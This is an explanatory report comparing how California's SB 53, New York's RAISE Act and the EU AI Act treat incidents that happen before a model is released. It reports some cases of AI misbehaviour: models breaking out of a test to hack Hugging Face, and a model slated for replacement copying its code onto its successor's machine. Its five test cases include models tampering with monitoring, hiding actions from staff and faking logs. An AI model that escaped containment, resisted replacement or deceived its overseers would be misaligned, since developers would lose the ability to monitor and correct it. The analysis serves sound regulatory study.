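# Do AI incident-reporting laws cover events inside AI companies before a model is released?

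## Which laws require AI incident reports, and what happens before a model is released?

AI incident-reporting laws require developers of the most capable AI models to notify a public authority when certain dangerous or harmful events involve those models. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Illinois has since approved a similar law, SB 315, with the same definition of a reportable event. The European Union's 2024 AI Act also imposes a reporting duty.

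AI companies understand their models far better than governments do, and they may be reluctant to disclose events that embarrass them. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that mandatory reporting narrows this knowledge gap and gives governments real events to learn from while there is still no agreement on good practice.

The gap in the reporting laws is widest before a model is released. A company trains a model, tests it and often works with it for weeks or months before anyone outside can try it, and incidents can happen at any point. In July 2026, for instance, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a closed test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is not obvious that any of the laws required OpenAI to report this.

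### Whom the laws bind, and since when

New York's amended RAISE Act, signed on March 27, 2026, follows the text of California's law in most respects, as the law firm Cooley explained in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original act on condition that the legislature amend it. Both states' laws concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The official definition, on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so a company can exceed the threshold by building on an older model.

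A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins to train such a model, even if it has not finished or sold it. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks it has assessed from its own use of its models. Frontier developers of any size must report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to report. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes this limit in California, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote RAISE, has the same limit. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore be required to report an incident but face no fine under these provisions for failing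 to do so.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with systemic risk, and *Article 51* presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A voluntary Code of Practice contains much of the practical detail, including how to report an incident, and providers can follow it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined and has to show compliance by other means.

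| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models that they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Presumption above 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold | Over $500 million a year for large developers | Over $500 million a year for large developers | None |
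| Date of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties: August 2, 2025. Fining powers: August 2, 2026 |

There are two European dates because providers had to comply for a year before the Commission could punish them. During that year, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, relied on "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission can now also impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

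These thresholds can all change. The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether the state's definitions still fit the technology. The European Commission can amend the EU thresholds.

### From training to release

A model is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights. They scale the signals that pass between the artificial neurons of a network, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Toward a Federal Framework*, and so determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, first in a long run on a vast body of data, called pretraining, and then in shorter rounds that teach the model to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse harmful requests. The theft of weights comes up often in these laws because anyone with a copy of the finished weights and the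 necessary hardware can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

Developers test a model during and after training. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its operators. Testers who want to know the upper limit of a model's abilities have good reason to remove its safeguards first, because if the model refuses to attempt an attack, they learn little about whether it could carry one out. According to Kodama and Chen, the access that the Code of Practice recommends for evaluators may include versions with minimal guardrails. Before the July test that ended at Hugging Face, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity.

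Internal use means that the developer uses a model in its own business, whether or not it ever releases the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the most sensitive uses as AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used the coding agent Codex to monitor and debug a training run for later versions of Codex.

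Safeguards can also be weaker for models used in-house. Kwon and Casper (2026) report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, because the users are employees and restrictions get in the way of research. An in-house model may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot would get, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code or launching training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described internal systems with fewer safety constraints, but presented this as speculative because outsiders had so little information. The evidence has improved since then, though most of it still comes from what companies have chosen to publish.

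Developers often give outsiders limited access to a model between internal use and public release. They may lend it to independent evaluators or offer a preview to selected customers, and the state laws treat these two groups differently. The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, but they exclude access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, as the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. A preview for a handful of paying customers would seem to count as deployment even though the public cannot use the model, but months of testing by an outside laboratory would not.

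Public release is the last stage, and a model may never reach it. The closest concept in EU law is "placing on the market," which means the first time a provider makes the model available on the EU market.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through most of these stages in the first half of 2026. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on February 24, after reviewing the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends). Six weeks later, on April 7, the company published its *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and test results. In a risk report on the model, Anthropic described using it heavily within the company for coding and data generation and offering a limited preview to certain customers, but no general access. The stages overlapped, since staff were already using Mythos widely late in its development. Kwon and Casper expect such overlap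 to be common. A company doesn't need to freeze an internal model into numbered versions, so it can keep adjusting the model while people use it, and no single date separates development from use.

### Why the best model may be one the public has never seen

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model when the system card appeared, but the general public could not use it, partly because of its capabilities. According to CSIS, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself, and its restricted release led the White House to briefly consider a government review of such models before deployment.

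*How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives two older examples: OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, an early "reasoning" model, secret for ten months. Its main point, however, is that competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after training and testing, so their staff do not learn about new capabilities much earlier than everyone else. Arnold and Llerena think the gap may widen again, as models gain abilities that are dangerous to release and as companies use them to speed up their own AI research.

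Both could be right about different models. Commercial pressure shortens the wait before release for an ordinary product, but has much less effect on a model that its developer considers too risky to sell. For the reporting laws, the length of the wait may matter less than what the model is allowed to do during it. Even six weeks leaves plenty of time for an incident if the model can change the company's code.

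A misaligned or compromised model in that position could distort safety research, plant vulnerabilities in software or corrupt the training data of its successors, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing, because an internal model produces almost none of the evidence that emerges after release, when customers complain, researchers and rivals examine the model, and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug development, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing.

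### The kind of event and the scope of the law

In everyday safety work, an incident is either an event that caused harm or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. When a pilot narrowly avoids another aircraft, for example, investigators may learn nearly as much as they would from a crash. AI laws use narrower terms. The state laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", which they define by four categories, and the EU requires reports of a "serious incident", which it defines by the harm that follows.

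Three of the four state categories of reportable incident require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena stress. The harm required ranges from a bodily injury to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Most near misses inside a company will therefore not have to be reported, whether or not the model has been released.

The other possibility is that the event would qualify but the law does not apply to the model. The developer may fall below the computing threshold, or the model may have no connection with New York. Most important here, the law may not yet apply at the model's current stage. The EU rules are unclear on this point. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, part of its explanatory preamble, excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market. But the Commission's guidelines start a general-purpose model's lifecycle, and the duties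 that go with it, at the beginning of pretraining, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Kwon and Casper trace such gaps to product regulation, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that the risk comes from customers. That assumption works fairly well for products like toasters but poorly for a model that helps build its own successor.

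The two problems need different fixes. If a legislature added near misses to the list of reportable events, companies would still not have to report those involving models outside the law's scope. Extending the law to every model from the first day of training would not require companies to report a theft of weights if the duty still depended on somebody getting hurt.

### Five test cases

The following cases show how the laws compare on the same facts. In each one, the developer is above the thresholds and has not released the model.

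- Case A: an intruder copies the weights of an unfinished model. Nobody gets hurt.
- Case B: a model in training tampers with the system that monitors it.
- Case C: a model in internal use hides its actions from staff. There is no effect outside the company.
- Case D: an unreleased model under test disrupts a hospital, and a patient suffers an injury.
- Case E: a test finds that a model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon.

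Case A is mainly a security failure, and the model may not have misbehaved. In Cases B and C, the model works against its developer's oversight, which many safety researchers regard as a warning sign even if no damage follows. The model in B is still in training, while the one in C is already doing real work. In Case D someone was harmed, so the model's unreleased status matters more. In Case E, a test worked as intended, without any mishap, and the company learned something about its model that a government would very much want to know.

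## Does California's SB 53 cover incidents during training, testing and internal use?

SB 53 can require a report about a model that nobody outside the company has used, because its definition of a critical safety incident does not mention release. But few events inside a company will meet that definition, because most of it requires that someone be hurt and the rest requires a difficult judgment about catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether a partly trained model counts as a "frontier model".

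### The four categories

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put the definition in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of these categories:

- Weights: unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized alteration or copying of them, leads to death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
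- Loss of control: loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke the behavior, and it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The weights category applies regardless of who the intruder is. It could be a foreign spy, an employee without permission or, arguably, the model itself, if it copied its own weights to an outside server. But an injury has to follow, so a thief would have to run the model and use it in a way that hurts someone, quite possibly months later and out of the developer's sight. The developer would then have to learn of the injury and connect it with the theft. Although one minor injury is enough, this category will seldom give California early warning of a theft.

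Catastrophic harm is a much higher bar. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
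- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

The catastrophic-harm category is more naturally read as covering only harm on the full catastrophic scale, because a risk of more than 50 casualties has not materialized if three people die. The legal research institute LawAI reads it this way in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* (2026). But the category requires "harm" without giving a number of its own, so one could argue that a smaller harm from the same kind of event is enough.

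The law does not define "loss of control". The phrase clearly fits a model that escapes from its developer, and it may also fit one that malfunctions in a way its operators cannot stop. Property damage alone does not make a loss of control reportable. If a runaway model destroyed $900 million worth of data but injured nobody, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control, and the damage would be too small for the catastrophic-harm category.

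### When deception is reportable

The deception category matters most before release because it is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It has three conditions, and each is open to interpretation.

The model must use "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Lying to a customer is not enough, and open disobedience may not be either. A model that shuts down a logging program in plain view has interfered with monitoring, but it may not have deceived anyone. The condition fits much better if the model also writes false log entries to hide the shutdown. The law does not specify whether the model has to intend the deception, which is a problem because researchers disagree about when it makes sense to attribute intentions to a model.

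The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers often build tests to find out whether a model will deceive them. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes one in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version. Without the exclusion, a developer might have to consider filing a report whenever such a test elicited deception, which would give it a reason to run fewer of them.

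The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. If a model does so during a test of its hacking skills, the developer cannot rely on the exclusion. Other cases are less clear. Testers might set up a fake monitoring system to see whether a model disables it, and the model might then tamper with the real one. "This behavior" may or may not include that tampering, which is of the kind the testers wanted to provoke but happened outside the setting they built. A regulator could reasonably treat it as an incident. The exclusion does not apply to the other categories, so an injury that a model causes during a test can count whatever the test was for.

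The hardest condition is that the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer has to decide whether an internal episode shows that a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage has become materially more likely. The law does not specify whether the increase is relative to the risk before the episode or to the developer's previous estimate of that risk. These can differ, because a model's deception may show that the developer had underestimated the risk without making the model any more dangerous.

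LawAI argues that no developer can make this judgment with confidence. A company that wants to report can usually justify doing so, and one that doesn't want to can argue that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe or that other safeguards would have stopped it. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents and what thresholds they use for dangerous capabilities. These frameworks may settle some cases, but each company would then largely be applying its own standard.

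### Why release is not a condition

SB 53 ties some duties to release, such as the requirement that a developer publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model (lending the model to outside evaluators does not count as deployment). But the incident-reporting duty applies to any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and none of the four incident categories uses the word "deploy".

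Under SB 53's definition, a catastrophic risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The first three can all happen before anyone outside the company has access.

The report form also shows that incidents during internal use can count. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model". The July 2025 bill listed only the first three items, and the Legislature added the fourth later. The fourth item does not quite prove that the law covers unreleased models, since a company can also use a released model internally. But the definition of an incident does not include the word "deploy", so an incident can count even if the model has not been released.

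The form does not mention training or testing, but the evaluation exclusion suggests that the law covers models being tested. If it did not, the Legislature would have had little reason to exclude one particular type of test.

A company would have only weak support for arguing that the reporting duty begins at release, because the definition contains no release requirement. It could cite one of the Legislature's findings (the explanatory statements at the start of the act), which links incident reporting to "monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI. It could also cite the committee's discussion of the duty under the theme of monitoring after deployment. But another finding describes reports as a way for government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge, and capabilities emerge in training. The committee also wrote, when explaining a separate duty to disclose internal-use risks,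 that the most serious risks may appear well before deployment.

### Unfinished and smaller models

Whether SB 53 covers a model still in training depends on two definitions that don't match. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, because the law counts the computing power it "intends to use", but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

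Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and something goes wrong after 5 × 10^25, a sixth of the way through. The company is already a frontier developer. There are at least three views of whether the model is a frontier model:

- It is not, because "was trained" refers to a model whose training is complete.
- It is not yet, but will be once the running total passes 10^26, a third of the way through this run.
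- It already is, because the definition of a developer refers to someone who has only begun to train "a frontier model", so the Legislature used that term for models at the very start of training.

Requiring complete training would be hard to apply because later fine-tuning counts toward a model's total computing power, and a developer may keep fine-tuning for as long as it uses the model. The broadest view has real support in the text, but its supporters have to explain why the Legislature included intended computing power in the definition of the developer and left it out of the definition of the model. Using the running total probably best fits both the law's past tense and the way it adds up computing power. On that view, SB 53 covers the later part of a large training run but not the beginning. Neither the developer of a new model nor the state could be certain that this reading is correct.

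The doubt matters less for internal use, because a company normally starts using a model only after most of its training is done. An in-house variant of an existing frontier model is also likely to qualify as a frontier model from the start, because the original model's training counts too.

Smaller models are a clearer gap. If a model never exceeds 10^26 operations, its developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving it, even if the same company has larger models and is plainly a frontier developer. This could exclude some capable systems, since LawAI expects more efficient training methods to produce models below the threshold that outperform today's frontier models, probably soon. LawAI also notes that the public cannot tell whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was above the threshold. Without knowing how much computing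 power went into a model, outsiders cannot determine whether its developer had to report an incident.

According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on the definition of a frontier model, but it doesn't have to address the definition of a critical safety incident.

### How the definition narrowed in 2025

An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered many more internal events. The table compares the bill as it stood on July 8, 2025, the changes its author accepted for a committee hearing on July 16, and the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29.

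| | Bill of July 8 | Amendments of July 16 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any foundation model of a large developer | No change | Frontier models only |
| Weights accessed, altered or copied | Reportable without harm | No change | Only with death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | With death, injury or financial or property damage | With death, injury or property damage | Only with death or bodily injury |
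| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | No change | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Casualties in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |

SB 53 followed a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended a system for reporting adverse events. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened SB 53 in July with that report in mind. Its amendments broadened the bill by halving the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk, and they added a fifth type of critical safety incident. This addition would have required a developer to report the first time one of its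 models reached a threshold for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk set in the developer's own safety protocol.

The committee reasoned that companies already used such thresholds. Google had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had disclosed that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Since the amended bill would make developers publish their thresholds anyway, the committee wanted the state to know when a model crossed one.

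Most of this had been removed by September. The committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says the bill's author had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The changes it lists include limiting some incident categories to events that "actually result in harm" and excluding models below the computing threshold. It gives no separate reason for either change, and its list does not specifically mention the removal of the fifth category. The amendments were printed only the week before the hearing, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

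In July, the bill's list of dangerous capabilities included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a human hacker directs a model step by step may therefore fall outside that part of the law, even if it causes great damage.

### The case for a narrow definition

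The July wording had its own problems. It covered unauthorized access to the weights of any foundation model that a large developer owned, which apparently included an employee opening the wrong file of a small experimental model. It also covered deception by a model, however minor, so a research model that faked a log entry to pass a coding exercise might have triggered a report to the state. Developers see a lot of strange behavior in training, and an agency that received reports of all of it could easily miss the important ones.

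Injury is also relatively easy to verify. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so it can fairly expect to know in advance what the law requires. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected to the September version. In a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, they wrote that a company may not know all the facts when a report is due, and that the penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also worried that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the risk summaries that companies send to the state. A report on stolen weights or a failed safeguard would be at least as sensitive.

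Politics was probably another reason the bill was narrowed. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after the Legislature passed it. The narrower bill became law with the support of Anthropic, which praised it for relying on disclosure rather than detailed technical mandates. It is impossible to know whether Newsom would have signed the July version.

These arguments justify a precise definition, but they do not show that a precise definition must require an injury. The bill's sponsors were already calling its list of incidents "tightly defined" in July, when it covered the theft of model weights even if no one was injured. A theft is an observable event, and its date may be easier to establish than the date and cause of an injury that follows from it. LawAI similarly prefers to base reporting on objective events rather than a developer's judgment about risk. It warns that the current wording will often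 miss a foreign state's theft of weights, or an AI agent that escapes its test environment and carries out a cyberattack. The deception category, which requires no injury, is the least precise of the four. The September changes narrowed the law but also made it less certain in that category.

California may soon change the definition. After a series of incidents in which AI models went rogue, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations include broader incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Four lawmakers had drafted bills by December 1, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised "full incident reporting" (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*,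 2026). But the Legislature had passed none of those bills, so the 2025 definition still applied.

### The five cases under California law

The comparison with the July 16 version shows how much the final amendments changed the outcome for events inside a company.

| Case | July 16 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| A: weights of an unfinished model copied, nobody hurt | Reportable | Not reportable |
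| B: model in training tampers with its monitoring | Reportable if it used deception | Uncertain |
| C: model in internal use hides its actions from staff | Reportable if it got around controls or monitoring | Uncertain, but a stronger case than B |
| D: model under test disrupts a hospital, patient injured | Reportable if control was lost | Probably reportable |
| E: test finds major help with biological weapons | Reportable if it reached the developer's threshold for the first time | Not reportable |

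The theft in Case A does not fit the weights category because nobody was injured, whether or not the unfinished model counts as a frontier model. The law's faster reporting duty for imminent danger does not apply either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If somebody later used the stolen weights to injure a person, the developer might then have to report, depending largely on whether the unfinished model counts as a frontier model.

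In Case B, the developer would have to work through every condition of the deception category. Ordinary training is not an evaluation, so the exclusion probably does not apply, although a training exercise designed to provoke tampering would complicate this. The nature of the tampering matters more. Disabling a monitor to free up memory looks like a fault or a shortcut, while feeding it false data looks like deception. The developer would also have to consider whether the catastrophic-risk condition is met and whether the model has passed the computing threshold, which an early training run may not have done. A company with a weak model at an early stage could have a respectable legal argument for not reporting.

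The argument is harder to make in Case C. Hiding actions from staff is close to the plain meaning of deceiving the developer, the model is doing real work rather than taking a test, and its training has probably passed 10^26 operations. It also doesn't matter that nothing happened outside the company. The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, which depends on what the model hid. Hiding a skipped software test probably wouldn't demonstrate that risk. But if a model with strong hacking skills hid that it had given itself access to the company's security systems, the company would find it hard to defend a decision not to report.

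Case D fits the loss-of-control category, for which one injured patient is enough. It does not matter that the model was unreleased and under test. The main doubt is whether the developer lost control of the model. Suppose the testers told the model to attack a simulated hospital, and a configuration error directed it to a real one. The developer might argue that the model did what the testers asked, so the company made a mistake but did not lose control. That reading seems strained if nobody at the company knew what the model was doing or could stop it in time, but it remains possible because the law does not define loss of control. The developer could also dispute whether the disruption caused the injury, particularly if the patient was already seriously ill.

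Case E fits none of the categories, because a worrying test result is neither an injury nor a deception. SB 53 therefore does not require an incident report when a company discovers that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Large developers send the state quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, which might include the finding, depending on what the company chose to assess. An earlier version of the bill, in place for about two months in 2025, would have required an incident report if the result crossed the company's own threshold.

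## Does New York's RAISE Act reach further than California's law?

For events inside AI companies, New York's law goes only slightly further than California's. The amended RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident by the same four categories as California's law, so a developer doesn't have to report a theft of model weights to either state if nobody is injured. New York gives developers less time to report and lets a state office make rules. Its law also has a geographical limit that matters most for unreleased models. In June 2025, the New York Legislature passed a much broader bill that would have covered several kinds of internal event.

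### The definition passed in June 2025

The original bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers to report any "safety incident". This included any "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

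A safety incident could also be one of four kinds of event that fell well short of a disaster:

- Autonomous behavior: a model did something that no user had requested.
- Weights: someone stole, misused, accidentally released or gained unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights "escaped".
- Failed controls: a technical or administrative control failed critically.
- Unauthorized use: someone used the model without permission.

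The event did not have to hurt anyone, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Without that condition, the list would have covered an unmanageable number of events. For example, coding agents often delete files nobody asked them to touch, which counts as autonomous behavior.

The condition resembles the last part of California's deception category and depends just as much on the developer's judgment. But the 2025 wording was easier to satisfy because any increase in risk was enough, while the enacted text requires a material one. The event also only had to provide evidence of the increase. A company that finds falsified logs may have such evidence long before it can demonstrate that its model is more dangerous than it thought.

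The bill had no exclusion for tests designed to provoke bad behavior. If a model did something dangerous on its own during such a test, the developer might have had to report it.

Release was not part of the definition. The bill even counted internal use of a model as deployment, except use to train, develop or evaluate models or to comply with the law. A company would have needed a written safety protocol before using a new model in its ordinary business, even if no outsider had access. Under the amended act, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party.

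The two versions also differ in which companies they cover. The 2025 bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue, so a well-funded start-up could have faced penalties for not reporting. It also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Under the amended act, a distilled model counts only if its training exceeds 10^26 operations. But the original bill was narrower in applying only to a company that "has trained" a frontier model, which left out a newcomer partway through its first large training run. The amended act covers such a company from the start of training.

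### The five cases under both versions

The table assumes that each model has enough of a connection with New York for the law to apply.

| Case | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| A: weights of an unfinished model copied, nobody hurt | Reportable if the theft gave evidence of increased risk | Not reportable |
| B: model in training tampers with its monitoring | Reportable if the tampering gave evidence of increased risk | Uncertain |
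| C: model in internal use hides its actions from staff | Reportable if the episode gave evidence of increased risk | Uncertain, but a stronger case than B |
| D: model under test disrupts a hospital, patient injured | Probably reportable | Probably reportable |
| E: test finds major help with biological weapons | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |

Case A is the clearest loss. A spokesman for State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Assemblymember Alex Bores, told the San Francisco Public Press that Gounardes regarded the theft of weights as a serious warning in itself. The newspaper describes the original duty to report a theft as unconditional, but under the bill's text a theft, like other incidents, had to be reported only if there was evidence of increased risk. That evidence would have been easy to find if a foreign intelligence service had copied a nearly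 finished model with strong hacking skills. The theft of a weak early version might not have qualified. Such a version might not have been a frontier model either, because the 2025 bill, like the current law, did not make clear whether a partly trained model counts.

In Cases B and C, the developer would not have had to decide whether its model had deceived anyone. Tampering with a monitor is behavior that no user requested, and if the monitor stopped working, a control also failed. An in-house model that hides what it is doing is also doing something no user requested, since the staff are its users. The remaining dispute would have been about risk.

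The amended act is clearer about Case D than the 2025 bill was. One injured patient is far from a critical harm, so under the bill the developer would have had to decide whether the disruption showed an increased risk of one. It probably did, if a model attacked a real hospital without anyone intending it. Under the amended act, the injury is enough to require a report if the developer has lost control of the model.

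Case E would probably not have been covered by either version. The testers asked the model for help, so its behavior was not unrequested, and nobody stole it or used it without permission. If the testers switched off the safeguards on purpose, no control failed. The result would be excellent evidence of increased risk, but the bill required such evidence to come from one of its four kinds of event. The case might be covered if the safeguards were on and the testers got past them easily, because that could be a critical failure of a control. California's July 2025 amendments suited this case better because they covered the first time a model crossed a danger threshold.

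Early reporting on the rewrite overstated the loss. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, wrote that developers would have to disclose incidents only after harm had occurred. The deception category does not require harm to have occurred, so Cases B and C are uncertain under the amended act rather than plainly outside it.

### Why New York adopted California's text

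Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition of a "chapter amendment", a later law that rewrites one already signed. In December 2025, her office proposed replacing the whole act with text that almost copied SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). After negotiations, she signed the June version on December 19. The Public Press reported that this original version would take effect if the replacement was not law by March 19, 2026. Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, so the original's broader definition seems to have been in force for about a week.

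Hochul gave two main reasons. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states while the federal government failed to act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

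The complaint about specificity has some merit. "Behavior other than at the request of a user" is vague for a rule that carries a fine of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. But the replacement text is hardly more specific about deception.

Industry groups mostly argued for uniformity. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in New York, welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce "patchwork policy" for companies that operate in several states. That argument is strongest where two states' demands might conflict and weaker for incident reports, because a company could comply with a broad duty in New York and a narrow one in California by sending New York some extra reports. Applying two definitions during an emergency would be a real burden, but a large company could manage it. Lapowsky pointed out that New York would gain little from copying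 SB 53 except the power to punish violations itself, because the same companies already had to comply with it in California.

It is hard to tell how much political pressure influenced Governor Hochul's rewrite of the bill. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had more than $100 million and ran advertisements attacking Bores over the bill. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that this had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions, and supporters of the bill were raising money for her too. Lapowsky's sources also said the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had asked.

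The sponsors won back some provisions, including the 72-hour deadline and an oversight office with broader authority than California's. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists what they gave up, including a ban on releasing unsafe models and a rule that companies be covered based on computing cost instead of revenue. The maximum fines fell by 90 percent. Gounardes still called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores argued that it proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". But Gounardes told the Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach to the duty to report stolen weights, and that he hoped to fix this later.

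Illinois's SB 315, which uses the same definition, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Three states will then have such laws, none of which will require an incident report in Case A or Case E.

### When the 72 hours begin

California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours, but published summaries disagree about when that period starts. CIO Dive wrote that it starts when the developer learns of an incident, while Axios wrote that it starts when the developer determines that one occurred. The governor's signing memo, reproduced in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also refers only to a determination.

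Under the text enacted by the New York State Legislature, either of two events can start the 72 hours: the developer determines that there has been a critical safety incident, or it learns enough facts to support a "reasonable belief" that there has been one. The 2025 bill also had the reasonable-belief trigger, but its other trigger was learning of the incident.

The act does not specify which starting point applies if they fall on different days. The better reading is that the earlier date counts. A company might argue that it can wait for its own formal determination, but that would make the reasonable-belief trigger almost useless, because a company that has determined that an incident occurred must already have had a reasonable belief that it did.

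The difference can be several days. Suppose engineers find on a Monday that the records of a company's security system have been faked. By Wednesday they have good evidence that an in-house model did it and that the incident meets the other conditions of the deception category. A safety committee formally determines this the following Monday. If reasonable belief starts the clock, the report is due on Saturday of the first week. If only the determination starts it, the report is due on Thursday of the second week, and the company could gain more time by postponing the committee's meeting.

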